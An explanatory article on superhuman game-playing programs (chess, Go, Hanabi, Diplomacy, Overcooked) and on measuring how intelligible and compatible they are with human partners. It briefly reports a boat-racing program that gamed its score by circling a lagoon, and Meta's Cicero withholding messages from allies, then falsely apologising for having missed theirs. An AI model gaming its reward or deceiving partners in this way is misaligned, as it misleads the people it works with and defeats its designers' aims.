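# Making superhuman game-playing AI intelligible to human partners and compatible with them

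## How superhuman game programs work and what a human partner needs from them

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Specialists had thought play at that level was at least ten years away, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2020). No person now has a realistic chance against the best chess programs in an even game. People still use these programs to prepare openings, check finished games and practise, and sometimes play on the same side as one.

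Superhuman game programs are often awkward for people to use. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues note in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) that chess commentators call out "engine moves", which only a computer would play, and that players who adopt a program's recommendation often find they cannot follow it up. Even the best move on the board can be useless to a person who doesn't know how to continue. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs that stay strong, or strong enough, but whose play people can understand, work with and learn from.

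### How an engine picks one move

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a game by evaluating positions and, usually, searching ahead. Alan Turing proposed combining evaluation and search for chess in a 1952 paper, and engines still do so, though the techniques have changed. The version most relevant here is used by AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and by Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that volunteers built on the same design.

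Haque (2021) examined Leela on positions with so few pieces that the correct result is known exactly. In one, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and Black is to move. Black can give check from a1 or g1. The check from a1 only draws, because White can block with check by moving the queen to a6. Black then has to take the queen, the white king recaptures, and only the two kings remain. The check from g1 wins, because White's queen can block it only on squares where the white king cannot recapture. If the king moves instead, Black can force mate or win the queen with a few more checks.

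Leela's neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being played. Here it gave 0.1065 to the drawing check and 0.0974 to the winning one, so playing the policy's top move would have given up the win. The value is the expected result of the game from a position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). It was 0.0067 after the drawing check, which is about right, and 0.3477 after the winning one. Adding one and dividing by two converts a value to an expected score, with a draw counting as half a point, so 0.3477 becomes 0.67. That is too low for a won position, but the value still ranks the winning check above the drawing one.

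Search combines the two outputs. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, as a loop. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program carries the result back up the tree, updating the average value of every move along the path. At each fork it follows the move with the highest sum Q + U, where Q is the average value found below that move so far and U is a bonus for moves that have had little attention:

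U = c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position it is played from, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The policy determines where the search goes early on, and its influence fades as the number of visits grows. When the search has used all its visits, the program plays the most-visited move.

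Suppose that in Haque's position c is 2, the position has had a hundred visits, each of the two checks has had ten, and their average values still equal the network's first estimates. Adding value and bonus, the drawing check scores 0.007 + 0.194 = 0.20, and the winning check scores 0.348 + 0.177 = 0.52. The drawing check has a slightly larger bonus, but the winning check has a much higher value, so the next visit goes to g1. In Haque's actual run, the winning check took the lead after a few simulations.

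Search routinely corrects the policy's mistakes. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) examined 2,055,004 endings with a queen on each side. The policy alone chose a move that changed the correct result in 3,075 of them, and the program still did so in 36 after a search of 400 simulations. Search can also introduce mistakes when the program's value estimates are wrong. In one pawn ending, the policy favoured the winning pawn move, but a search of 1,600 simulations replaced it with a drawing king move, and the program settled on the win only at about 2,700 simulations.

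The program outputs a move, a number and a likely continuation. No step in its procedure produces a reason that a person could apply in another position.

### Learning from its own games or from people's

The network has to get its policy and its values from somewhere. AlphaZero got them from self-play, training in which a program learns only from games against or with copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random settings and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. The program played itself, using search for both sides, and after each game adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

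(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large network weights

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and v is the value the network predicted, so the squared term pulls predictions towards results. The sum runs over the legal moves, where π is the share of the search's visits that a move received and p is the probability the policy gave it. This term pulls the policy towards the search's distribution of visits. If the position above had come up in training, the update would have raised the policy's probability for the check from g1, and after a Black win it would have raised the value too. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the network improves because search is a little better than the network alone, so each new batch of games is slightly better than those the network has already trained on. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish,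 then the reigning champion program.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) formally defines the reward as zero for every position before the last one. Nothing in the formula refers to a person, so a win that any club player could have finished counts the same as one that depended on forty moves nobody else could find.

In imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, the network can have much the same form, but it is trained to predict the moves recorded in human games. Maia, the best-known chess example, was trained this way on tens of millions of games. It has a separate version for each band of skill and plays without search. Maia 1100 was trained on games by players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile there. Unlike Leela's policy, its policy predicts the move a player of that level would probably make, mistakes included.

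Stockfish came from an older line of engines. In 2017 it evaluated positions with a formula that people had written and tuned by hand, and it examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. The two lines have since become more alike. Stockfish 19, the newest full release, evaluates positions with a neural network that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

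### What an Elo difference means

Players and engines both have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. If A's rating is d points above B's, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), again counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%.

The formula predicts scores between engines well. In test matches by Pohl (2026), Stockfish 16 is rated 94 points below Stockfish 19, so the formula predicts that it will score 36.8%. It scored 36.9% over 3,000 games.

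Rating gaps are meaningful only within a single list, so they can't reliably predict how a person would score against an engine. Pohl rates Stockfish 19 at 3905, and Magnus Carlsen led the world chess federation's list for December 2026 with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. Taken at face value, the gap of 1,101 points would give Carlsen about two points in a thousand games. But Pohl chose 3905 as a fixed reference point, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines and people are too far apart for one scale to cover both. Ratings also differ between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, for two variants of chess with different starting positions.

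Handicap games show the gap between program and human more clearly. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a version of Leela tuned for such games won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela started each game a knight down, and each side had fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), people with an extra rook and much more time to think still needed near-perfect play to win. The program gradually reduced its deficit until one serious human error made the game close, and then it usually won through further small errors by the human.

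### The five games

Chess is a two-player game with six types of piece on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in draws.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player removes an opposing group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee.

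Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards but their own. The group has to lay down each colour in order from one to five, with a small supply of hints. Each hint may only point out a colour or a number in one player's hand.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their orders and reveal them all at once. Players rarely gain ground without help from a neighbour, and the rules don't make promises binding.

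In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, fill pots, and plate and deliver soup under a time limit. They score as a team, so a cook who blocks the other lowers their shared score.

### What a person needs from the program

A strong program can be a person's teammate, adviser, opponent or teacher, and chess has forms of all four. In the tag-team games that Hamade and colleagues set up, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak member of a team makes it. In "hand and brain", a format popular with grandmasters and amateurs, the brain names a type of piece and the hand decides which piece of that type to move, and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often makes a choice that is not the best because it suits his partner better. An ordinary engine playing as the brain would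 not adjust its choices to suit its partner.

A program acting as an adviser usually proposes a move and leaves the person to handle what follows. A teacher has a harder task, because the pupil must later handle new positions without the program. An opponent doesn't have to help the person during the game, but people can stop playing one they dislike. Researchers have studied these roles less than playing strength. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 recent lines of chess research and found collaboration between people and programs among the less explored topics. They also warn that a person doing better with help does not by itself show synergy. Anyone who copies Stockfish's moves will play better chess, but the pair will be no stronger than Stockfish alone.

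A person might want five qualities from such a program, and it can have some without the others. A program is *strong* when it wins games on its own. It is *human-like* when its moves resemble those people make, including their mistakes. A move is *intelligible* when a person can understand its purpose well enough to act on it. A program is *compatible* with a partner of a given skill and style when the two achieve good results together, so any claim of compatibility needs to specify the partner. Play is *acceptable* when people are willing to play with or against a program that plays that way, whatever the score.

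An endgame position in Haque shows that a move can be strong without being intelligible. White has a queen and a rook against a queen, is in check, and has four king moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. Leela picked a winning move from the start of its search, but with best play mate is still 131 single moves away, counting both sides. A person could copy the king move without learning anything about the sixty-odd moves White has to make after it. A poor move, on the other hand, can be easy to understand, as when a beginner at a school chess club brings the queen out on the second move to threaten mate on the fourth.

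In experiments by Hamade and colleagues, a much weaker chess player made a better partner than a stronger one. They built the weaker player by adding search to Maia 1100. It scored only 0.5% of the points against a small version of Leela in ordinary chess. But in hand-and-brain chess, when each of the two served as the brain for a Maia 1100 hand, its team scored about 60% against Leela's team. Resembling the partner was not enough to get this result, since plain Maia, the most human-like candidate, did not beat Leela's team when it took the strong player's seat. All the partners were programs, so the experiments show compatibility with Maia 1100 but not how a person would have fared in the same seat.

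Acceptability is a separate matter. A brain that steered every game into an early exchange of queens might raise its partner's score but bore the partner. Leela's handicap version had no partner to be compatible with, and it beat nearly everyone while playing a knight down, yet it quickly drew a following on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero attributes this to the program's results and its "engaging and spectacular playing style". This is the developers' opinion of their own program, but people did keep coming back to play it.

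## Why optimising for winning produces moves people cannot follow or accept

Move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one to press it towards the edge. Go players learn early to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes two people from DeepMind who were watching. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was in the London office, where the colleague explaining the match to the room stopped short in surprise. The group spent the next hour or two trying to guess AlphaGo's plan, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

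People struggle with what chess commentators call engine moves for several different reasons. A move may be good only if the player can continue like a computer. It may rely on an understanding shared only by copies of the same program, or belong to a style of play that people don't share. It may be reckless or rude. Or its merits may be impossible to explain in a way a person could understand. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

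### Moves that need a perfect follow-up

A program trained by self-play learns what a position is worth from games in which it made all the later moves itself. Search has a similar effect because, as visits accumulate, most go to the best continuation found so far, and the average value of a move approaches the value of that continuation. The resulting value predicts the outcome of a game between engines, and it can be badly wrong for a person who has to play on without the engine's help.

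Suppose an engine chooses between two moves, and a human partner will make the next one. Move A wins 80% of the time if the partner finds the one right continuation and 30% if not. Move B wins 70% of the time after a good continuation and 60% otherwise. The partner finds the right continuation 40% of the time after A and 70% of the time after B. The real winning chances are:

A: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

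B: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 67%

B is better for this partner by 17 points, but the engine plays A because it compares 80% with 70%. Those values are already correct for a player who never misses the continuation, so a faster computer would make the same choice. If B's figures stay the same, A is better only for a partner who finds its continuation more than 74% of the time.

The engine doesn't have the two figures that decide the matter, 40% and 70%, and it can't learn them from self-play because the partner never appears in those games. Hamade and colleagues describe the danger as leaving a weaker player in a position where a good move exists but the player can't find it. In their tag-team games, where the partners were again programs, Leela lost to teams whose senior player was weaker than Leela but allowed for its partner's mistakes.

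### Conventions that only one program knows

The engine in this example would have done very well with a copy of itself as its partner. In cooperative games, though, two equally strong programs can fail as partners just because they were trained separately.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers without knowing the other's choice. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they pull the same lever. The levers have no labels, so a player can't tell the nine apart.

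Early in self-play, a program will, by chance, pull one of the levers slightly more often than the rest. That lever then produces more matches, so training makes both players more likely to pull it, which produces still more matches. Eventually both players pull it every time and score 1.0, the maximum. If chance had favoured a different 1-point lever at the start, they would have learned to pull that one instead.

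A second program, trained separately, goes through the same process and is equally likely to end on any of the nine. The probability that both programs end on one particular lever is 1/9 × 1/9. There are nine levers on which they could meet, so they match with probability 9 × 1/81 = 1/9. Their expected score together is about 0.11. Had they both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out, they would have scored 0.9 every time. But a program that maximises its score with its own copy has no reason to give up a tenth of a point. In 30 training runs by Hu and colleagues, self-play programs reached 1.0 with themselves and failed with each other. (Their alternative, other-play, settles on the 0.9 lever.)

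The example depends on the levers having no labels, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes this part of the formal definition of the problem. Two people facing a row of real levers might both choose the one on the far left. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) had to number the levers so that language models could choose one, but shuffled the numbering differently for each player so that they couldn't use the numbers to coordinate. People solve many coordination problems through this kind of shared context, which a program that has only ever played itself lacks.

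The same failure appears in Hanabi, a much richer game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with one self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The programs averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, the first program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second responded to that hint by playing its second card.

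Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with a strong self-play program. They averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had made too many mistakes. The program had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so its ability to play well with separately trained versions of itself did not carry over to people. Inexperience can't explain the whole shortfall, because the same people scored higher with the other-play program.

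People have arbitrary conventions too, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. The car has to follow the rule that human drivers already use, because a different rule learned through self-play would be useless, however efficient.

### Diplomacy learned from scratch

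A chess or Go program doesn't need to share any conventions with its opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play is enough in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, sound self-play methods approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent, whether or not that opponent plays like a person.

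This guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, because its seven players need one another's help. An attack often needs a move order from one power and a support order from another, and the two must match exactly. France attacking with German support may work as well as Germany attacking with French support, but a player used to one arrangement will do badly among players used to the other.

Four of the same researchers had tested how much this matters in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). "No-press" means that players can't exchange messages and must infer each other's intentions from their orders. The team's program, DORA, learned without any human games. On each turn, a network proposes some promising sets of orders for every player. The program then computes an approximate equilibrium among them (in an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy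 alone) and trains the network on the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the program also searches for better ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units in the sets it already has.

The researchers first tried DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. They invited several of this version's top players and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. In the 26 games that counted, DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is much harder to play. Its total was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was still far from the ideal strategy, since a program the team trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time. But the human experts didn't find the weaknesses that program exploited, even with practice.

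For the full game, the team seated one program with six copies of another. The seven players split one point per game, so equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot, the main opponent, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-started" program was trained much like DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate orders from the original human policy throughout training.

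| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot does far worse among DORAs than the 11.0% DORA scores among SearchBots, so DORA's low score doesn't necessarily mean it is the weaker player. The two training runs of DORA also do badly among copies of each other, although they differ only in their random start. The human-started program beats SearchBot easily but still fails among DORAs. Most likely, training can settle on several incompatible ways of playing, and the starting point largely determines which one it reaches.

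All of these opponents were programs. In a tournament for the 2022 paper, a retrained DORA played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. It averaged 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Their skill ranged from beginner to expert. DORA was therefore mediocre among people, although it had beaten some of the best players in the two-player game.

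Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do and took no account of vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to count on Russia not attacking. Another said it attacked too many players at once, annoyed them and did badly as a result. DORA likely made these mistakes because grudges rarely improve a player's own result, so a program that learns only by playing copies of itself that maximise their own results will seldom encounter them. The experts also criticised its openings and pointed to blunders that had nothing to do with other players, so incompatibility with people may not explain all of its trouble in the full game.

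### What the reward leaves out

A game's scoring doesn't include everything people expect of its players. The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used those points to reward a program, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

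The points in CoastRunners were a poor substitute for winning the race, and a better reward would have fixed that. But even a reward for the actual result of a game can leave out things that matter to people. Suppose one plan guarantees a draw and another is equally likely to win or lose. A program that maximises its expected result rates the two plans equally, while a person may strongly prefer one.

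Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop one of Meta's programs, described this kind of risk to Dharna and colleagues. He had played against Diplodocus, a program for no-press Diplomacy that Meta trained partly on human games. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built mainly fleets. The fleets were little use for defence, so the plan depended on France leaving Germany's weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, but it later recaptured ground there and finished in an extremely strong position.

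Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas in his own play. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average, but he still won't use it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. In the terms used earlier, he finds the opening strong and intelligible but not acceptable.

A reward for results doesn't cover honesty either. Meta's program Cicero plays the version of Diplomacy with messages, and its designers required the messages to match its plans. Zijlstra noticed that when Cicero was about to do something an ally would dislike, it often sent the ally nothing. Every honest message would have hurt its position, so a filter for strategic value rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. The requirement about plans didn't prevent this lie, which Zijlstra presumes Cicero picked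 up from human games.

Designers can put some of these expectations into the reward, as the makers of the racing program Gran Turismo Sophy did with driving etiquette, but they first have to notice which expectations people hold.

### Good moves without a short explanation

The reaction to AlphaGo's move 37 had a different cause, which was that the spectators couldn't see why the move was good. AlphaGo had no partner who needed to continue the game or share a convention, and the move wasn't bad manners.

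Sometimes a move is puzzling only because it is new. Silver says move 37 is now part of Go knowledge, and top players study the corner openings that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, discovered. Poker changed in a similar way after the program Libratus defeated leading professionals in 2017. Libratus sometimes bet many times the amount in the pot. According to Noam Brown, who led its development, many top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. These bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

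Other moves remain hard to understand even after people study them. Jacob and colleagues note that people often struggle to understand the play of self-taught search programs even when they can question the program's analysis. Some good moves may have no short justification. Hamade and colleagues support this idea with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how a problem's difficulty grows with its size.

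The argument uses a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is such a problem, because a completed grid is quick to check, even though finding one may take a long time.

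It seems hard to give a short proof that White can force a win from a given position. A single winning line is not enough, because Black may play something else. White needs an answer to every Black reply, then to every reply after that. If Black has just two reasonable moves on each of twenty turns, there are 2²⁰ lines to cover, more than a million. A clever proof might treat many of them together. But for generalised chess, which extends the game to boards of any size, researchers believe that no form of proof stays short for every won position, which would put the problem outside NP. Nobody has proved this. If they are right, some winning moves on large enough boards have no short proof that they win.

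This doesn't settle anything about ordinary chess, because NP concerns what happens as boards grow without limit, and an 8 by 8 board has a fixed, if enormous, number of positions. In principle a finite table could list the correct result of each one, so complexity theory would count ordinary chess as an easy problem, even though the table would be impractical. The argument also concerns only the worst cases. A checkmate in one move has a very short proof on a board of any size. People also seldom need a proof. An explanation such as "this wins a pawn and gives nothing away" may be enough for someone to choose a move, even if it leaves out thousands of lines.

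Haque's ending with a queen and rook against a queen is more direct evidence about the real board, because the win takes so long. Even there, someone might find a simple rule for choosing the right king moves.

Hamade and colleagues avoid the question of explanation with a practical test. They count a strong player's moves as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can follow them up effectively. For the partner in the two-move example, B does much better on this test than A, even if nobody can explain either move.

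## How compatibility with people is measured

Hamade and colleagues' test judges a move by how well a weaker player continues after it, so it needs a partner and a score. Many researchers begin with an easier method and compare a program's moves with moves that people have already made. This requires no volunteers, because websites such as Lichess publish enormous numbers of human games. But a program can resemble people and still be a poor partner, so other researchers measure the results that a program and its partner achieve together. For Hanabi, researchers can now also test whether partners infer more from each other's hints than the hints literally contain.

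### Resemblance to human play

Move-matching accuracy is the share of recorded positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played:

accuracy = positions where the model's top move is the human's move / all positions tested

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, set up a chess version of this test that later researchers have followed. They drew 10,000 Lichess games for each band of 100 rating points, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They dropped each side's first five moves, because many players know them by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because such moves may be close to random. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

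"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" first tested how often versions of Stockfish that search only a few moves ahead, which websites offer as weaker opponents, choose the same move as a human player. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, even the weakest, predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, and the version with the deepest search matched the most moves overall. An engine can therefore be as easy to beat as a club player without making the same mistakes.

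No single model can get near 100% accuracy at every level, because stronger and weaker players choose different moves in the same position. Players of equal strength also differ. If 40% of players at one level castle in some position, 35% push a pawn and 25% trade queens, a model that predicts these proportions exactly will still have only 40% accuracy there. A model that gives castling a 90% probability will have the same accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the positions in the test. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model does better when one move is clearly best, such as an obvious recapture, so two accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same positions.

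Negative log-likelihood distinguishes the well-informed model from the overconfident one. It uses the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the move the human actually played in position i:

negative log-likelihood = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the model with the exact figures averages 1.08 in this position. If the overconfident model gives castling 90% and the other two moves 5% each, it averages 1.84, because it pays heavily whenever someone doesn't castle. The difference of 0.76 is the KL divergence between the players' choices, P, and the model's probabilities, Q. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

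KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over the moves a

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained their chess program Allie partly by minimising negative log-likelihood, though their main automatic test was accuracy. Negative log-likelihood can be hard to interpret because its best possible value isn't zero and is usually unknown. Most positions appear only once in the records, so a score of 1.5 could mean a bad model or unpredictable players.

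Both measures check moves one position at a time, and some researchers think this misses a player's style. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted a later version of Maia to sixteen leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov. When they added a search of 100 simulations, average accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. They then compared the player's moves with the model's as two whole collections. They projected the board before and after each move onto a grid of 15 by 15 cells, counted how often each cell came up, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of counts:

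JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

With base-2 logarithms, this measure is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Search lowered it from 0.141 to 0.101, so by this measure the model was closer to the players with search, although it matched far fewer of their moves.

That isn't strong evidence of a better imitation. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while the two most similar players differed by 0.101. On average, the model with search was about as far from its player as one champion was from the most similar other champion. The grid is also so coarse that many different moves share a cell, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search and projection may simply have smoothed out differences.

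A program meant to play at someone's level should also score about half the points against them. Zhang and colleagues define a skill calibration error for this. For a group B of games against people of similar rating,

error(B) = | program's performance rating in B − average rating of the people in B |

A program's performance rating is the rating that would predict its score. A program that scores 64% against players averaging 1500 has a performance rating of 1600, so its error is 100 points.

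Zhang and colleagues tested several programs in 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess, grouped into 200-point rating bands. When Allie chose moves directly from its policy, without search, its average error was 127 rating points. With a search that ran longer in positions where people would think longer, the average fell to 49, and the largest error in any band was 95. Yet the two versions matched human moves almost equally often, 55.7% and 55.9% of the time. Most of the difference in error came from games against the strongest players, where a few blunders decide the result. Without search, Allie was roughly even with players below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2400.

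A low error means that people will get an even game, but not necessarily one that feels human, since a developer could tune Stockfish, limited to a shallow search, to the same error.

### Results with a partner

In team chess, researchers measure the team's win-share:

win-share = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

A team that wins 50 games, draws 20 and loses 30 has a win-share of 60%. In the team experiments described earlier, both teams had the same weaker player, so apart from luck, any lead came from the stronger teammate. That teammate can help by playing good moves itself or by leaving its partner positions the partner can handle, and win-share doesn't distinguish between the two. Solo games help to separate them. Maia with search lost almost every solo point to Leela, so its team's lead in hand-and-brain chess can't have come from raw playing strength. A win-share applies only to the partner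 and opponents it was measured with.

Hanabi and Overcooked have no opponent, so the measure there is the team's average score. Suppose n programs have trained separately, and J(i, j) is the average score when programs i and j play together. Then

self-play score = Σ J(i, i) / n

cross-play score = Σ J(i, j) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play, like the one in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi test, shows that the programs relied on private conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* that such a drop doesn't show what the conventions were or where in the game the partners used them.

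A high cross-play score shows that a program doesn't depend on chance results of its own training run, but the program may still depend on habits that every program of the same design picks up and no person has. The self-play program that did badly with members of a board game club is an example.

### Human proxies

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use a human proxy, a program trained on human games to stand in for a person. The simplest proxy is trained by imitation learning to copy how people play.

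A program that trains with the same proxy that later tests it may learn that proxy's quirks and get an inflated score. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a common precaution. For each of five Overcooked kitchens, the researchers trained one proxy to imitate the players in about 70% of the recorded human sessions and another to imitate those in the rest, and used the second only for the final test. The test proxy learned from only five sessions in each of four kitchens and three in the fifth, which can hardly cover the ways people share a kitchen.

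Mistakes in a proxy can affect a program's design as well as its score. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared two criteria for selecting training situations by how well the resulting cooks did with a proxy. If the proxy is wrong about people, such a comparison can favour the wrong criterion. Only a test with people can show whether results with a proxy hold for them. The researchers also ran a test of this kind, in which 20 people played with their program in five kitchens that it hadn't trained in, and recorded both the scores and the players' ratings.

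Clones also tend to go wrong in situations that their data didn't cover. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which introduced a Hanabi benchmark, therefore built stronger proxies that were meant to keep the conventions in human games. To check this, the researchers paired the proxies with plain clones, and the pairs played well together. This rules out a proxy that has developed conventions only it understands. But the clones are themselves imperfect copies of people. If cloning misses some human habit, both partners may lack it and still play well together.

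### The convention gap

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) propose comparing how often plays in Hanabi fail with how often they would be expected to fail if the hints had only their literal meaning. This measure needs neither a proxy nor a change of partner.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. A play fails if the card isn't the next in its colour's stack, and the third failure ends the game. Before each play, the player's hidden hand could be any hand consistent with the hints received so far and the cards in view. The literal failure probability is the share of those possible hands in which the play would fail. It doesn't account for why the partner might have chosen a particular hint.

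In Fukushima and colleagues' worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that it is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The blue stack contains a blue 2 and another blue 3. The player drew the other cards in their hand after those hints, so they have no clues about them.

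| The card could be | Copies unaccounted for | Fits a stack? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight remaining copies don't fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. When hints restrict the other cards too, the calculation has to count whole hands:

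p̂ = Σ W(x) over possible hands x in which the play fails / Σ W(x) over all possible hands x

W(x) is the number of ways to deal hand x from the unseen cards. The convention gap over N plays is then

convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if play i failed and 0 if it succeeded. If players made a hundred plays like the one in the example and only ten failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

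### When the gap is zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on the record of the game, with no chat or peeking, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they produce.

The condition on the partner is the hard one to meet. A partner meets it by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or number. A partner who prefers to point at playable cards breaks it, because a hint about a card is then evidence that the card is playable. Even choosing at random among all legal hints breaks it slightly, because a hint must point to at least one card and so the number of legal hints depends on the hand.

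The proof applies Bayes' rule. Before the game, every order of the deck is equally likely. If the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content, the partner was equally likely to make them under every order that fits the record, so those orders remain equally likely. Counting them equally therefore gives the true chance of failure, and predicted and actual failures agree on average. In a simulation with partners built to meet this condition, the gap between the two was −0.01 points over 2.06 million plays.

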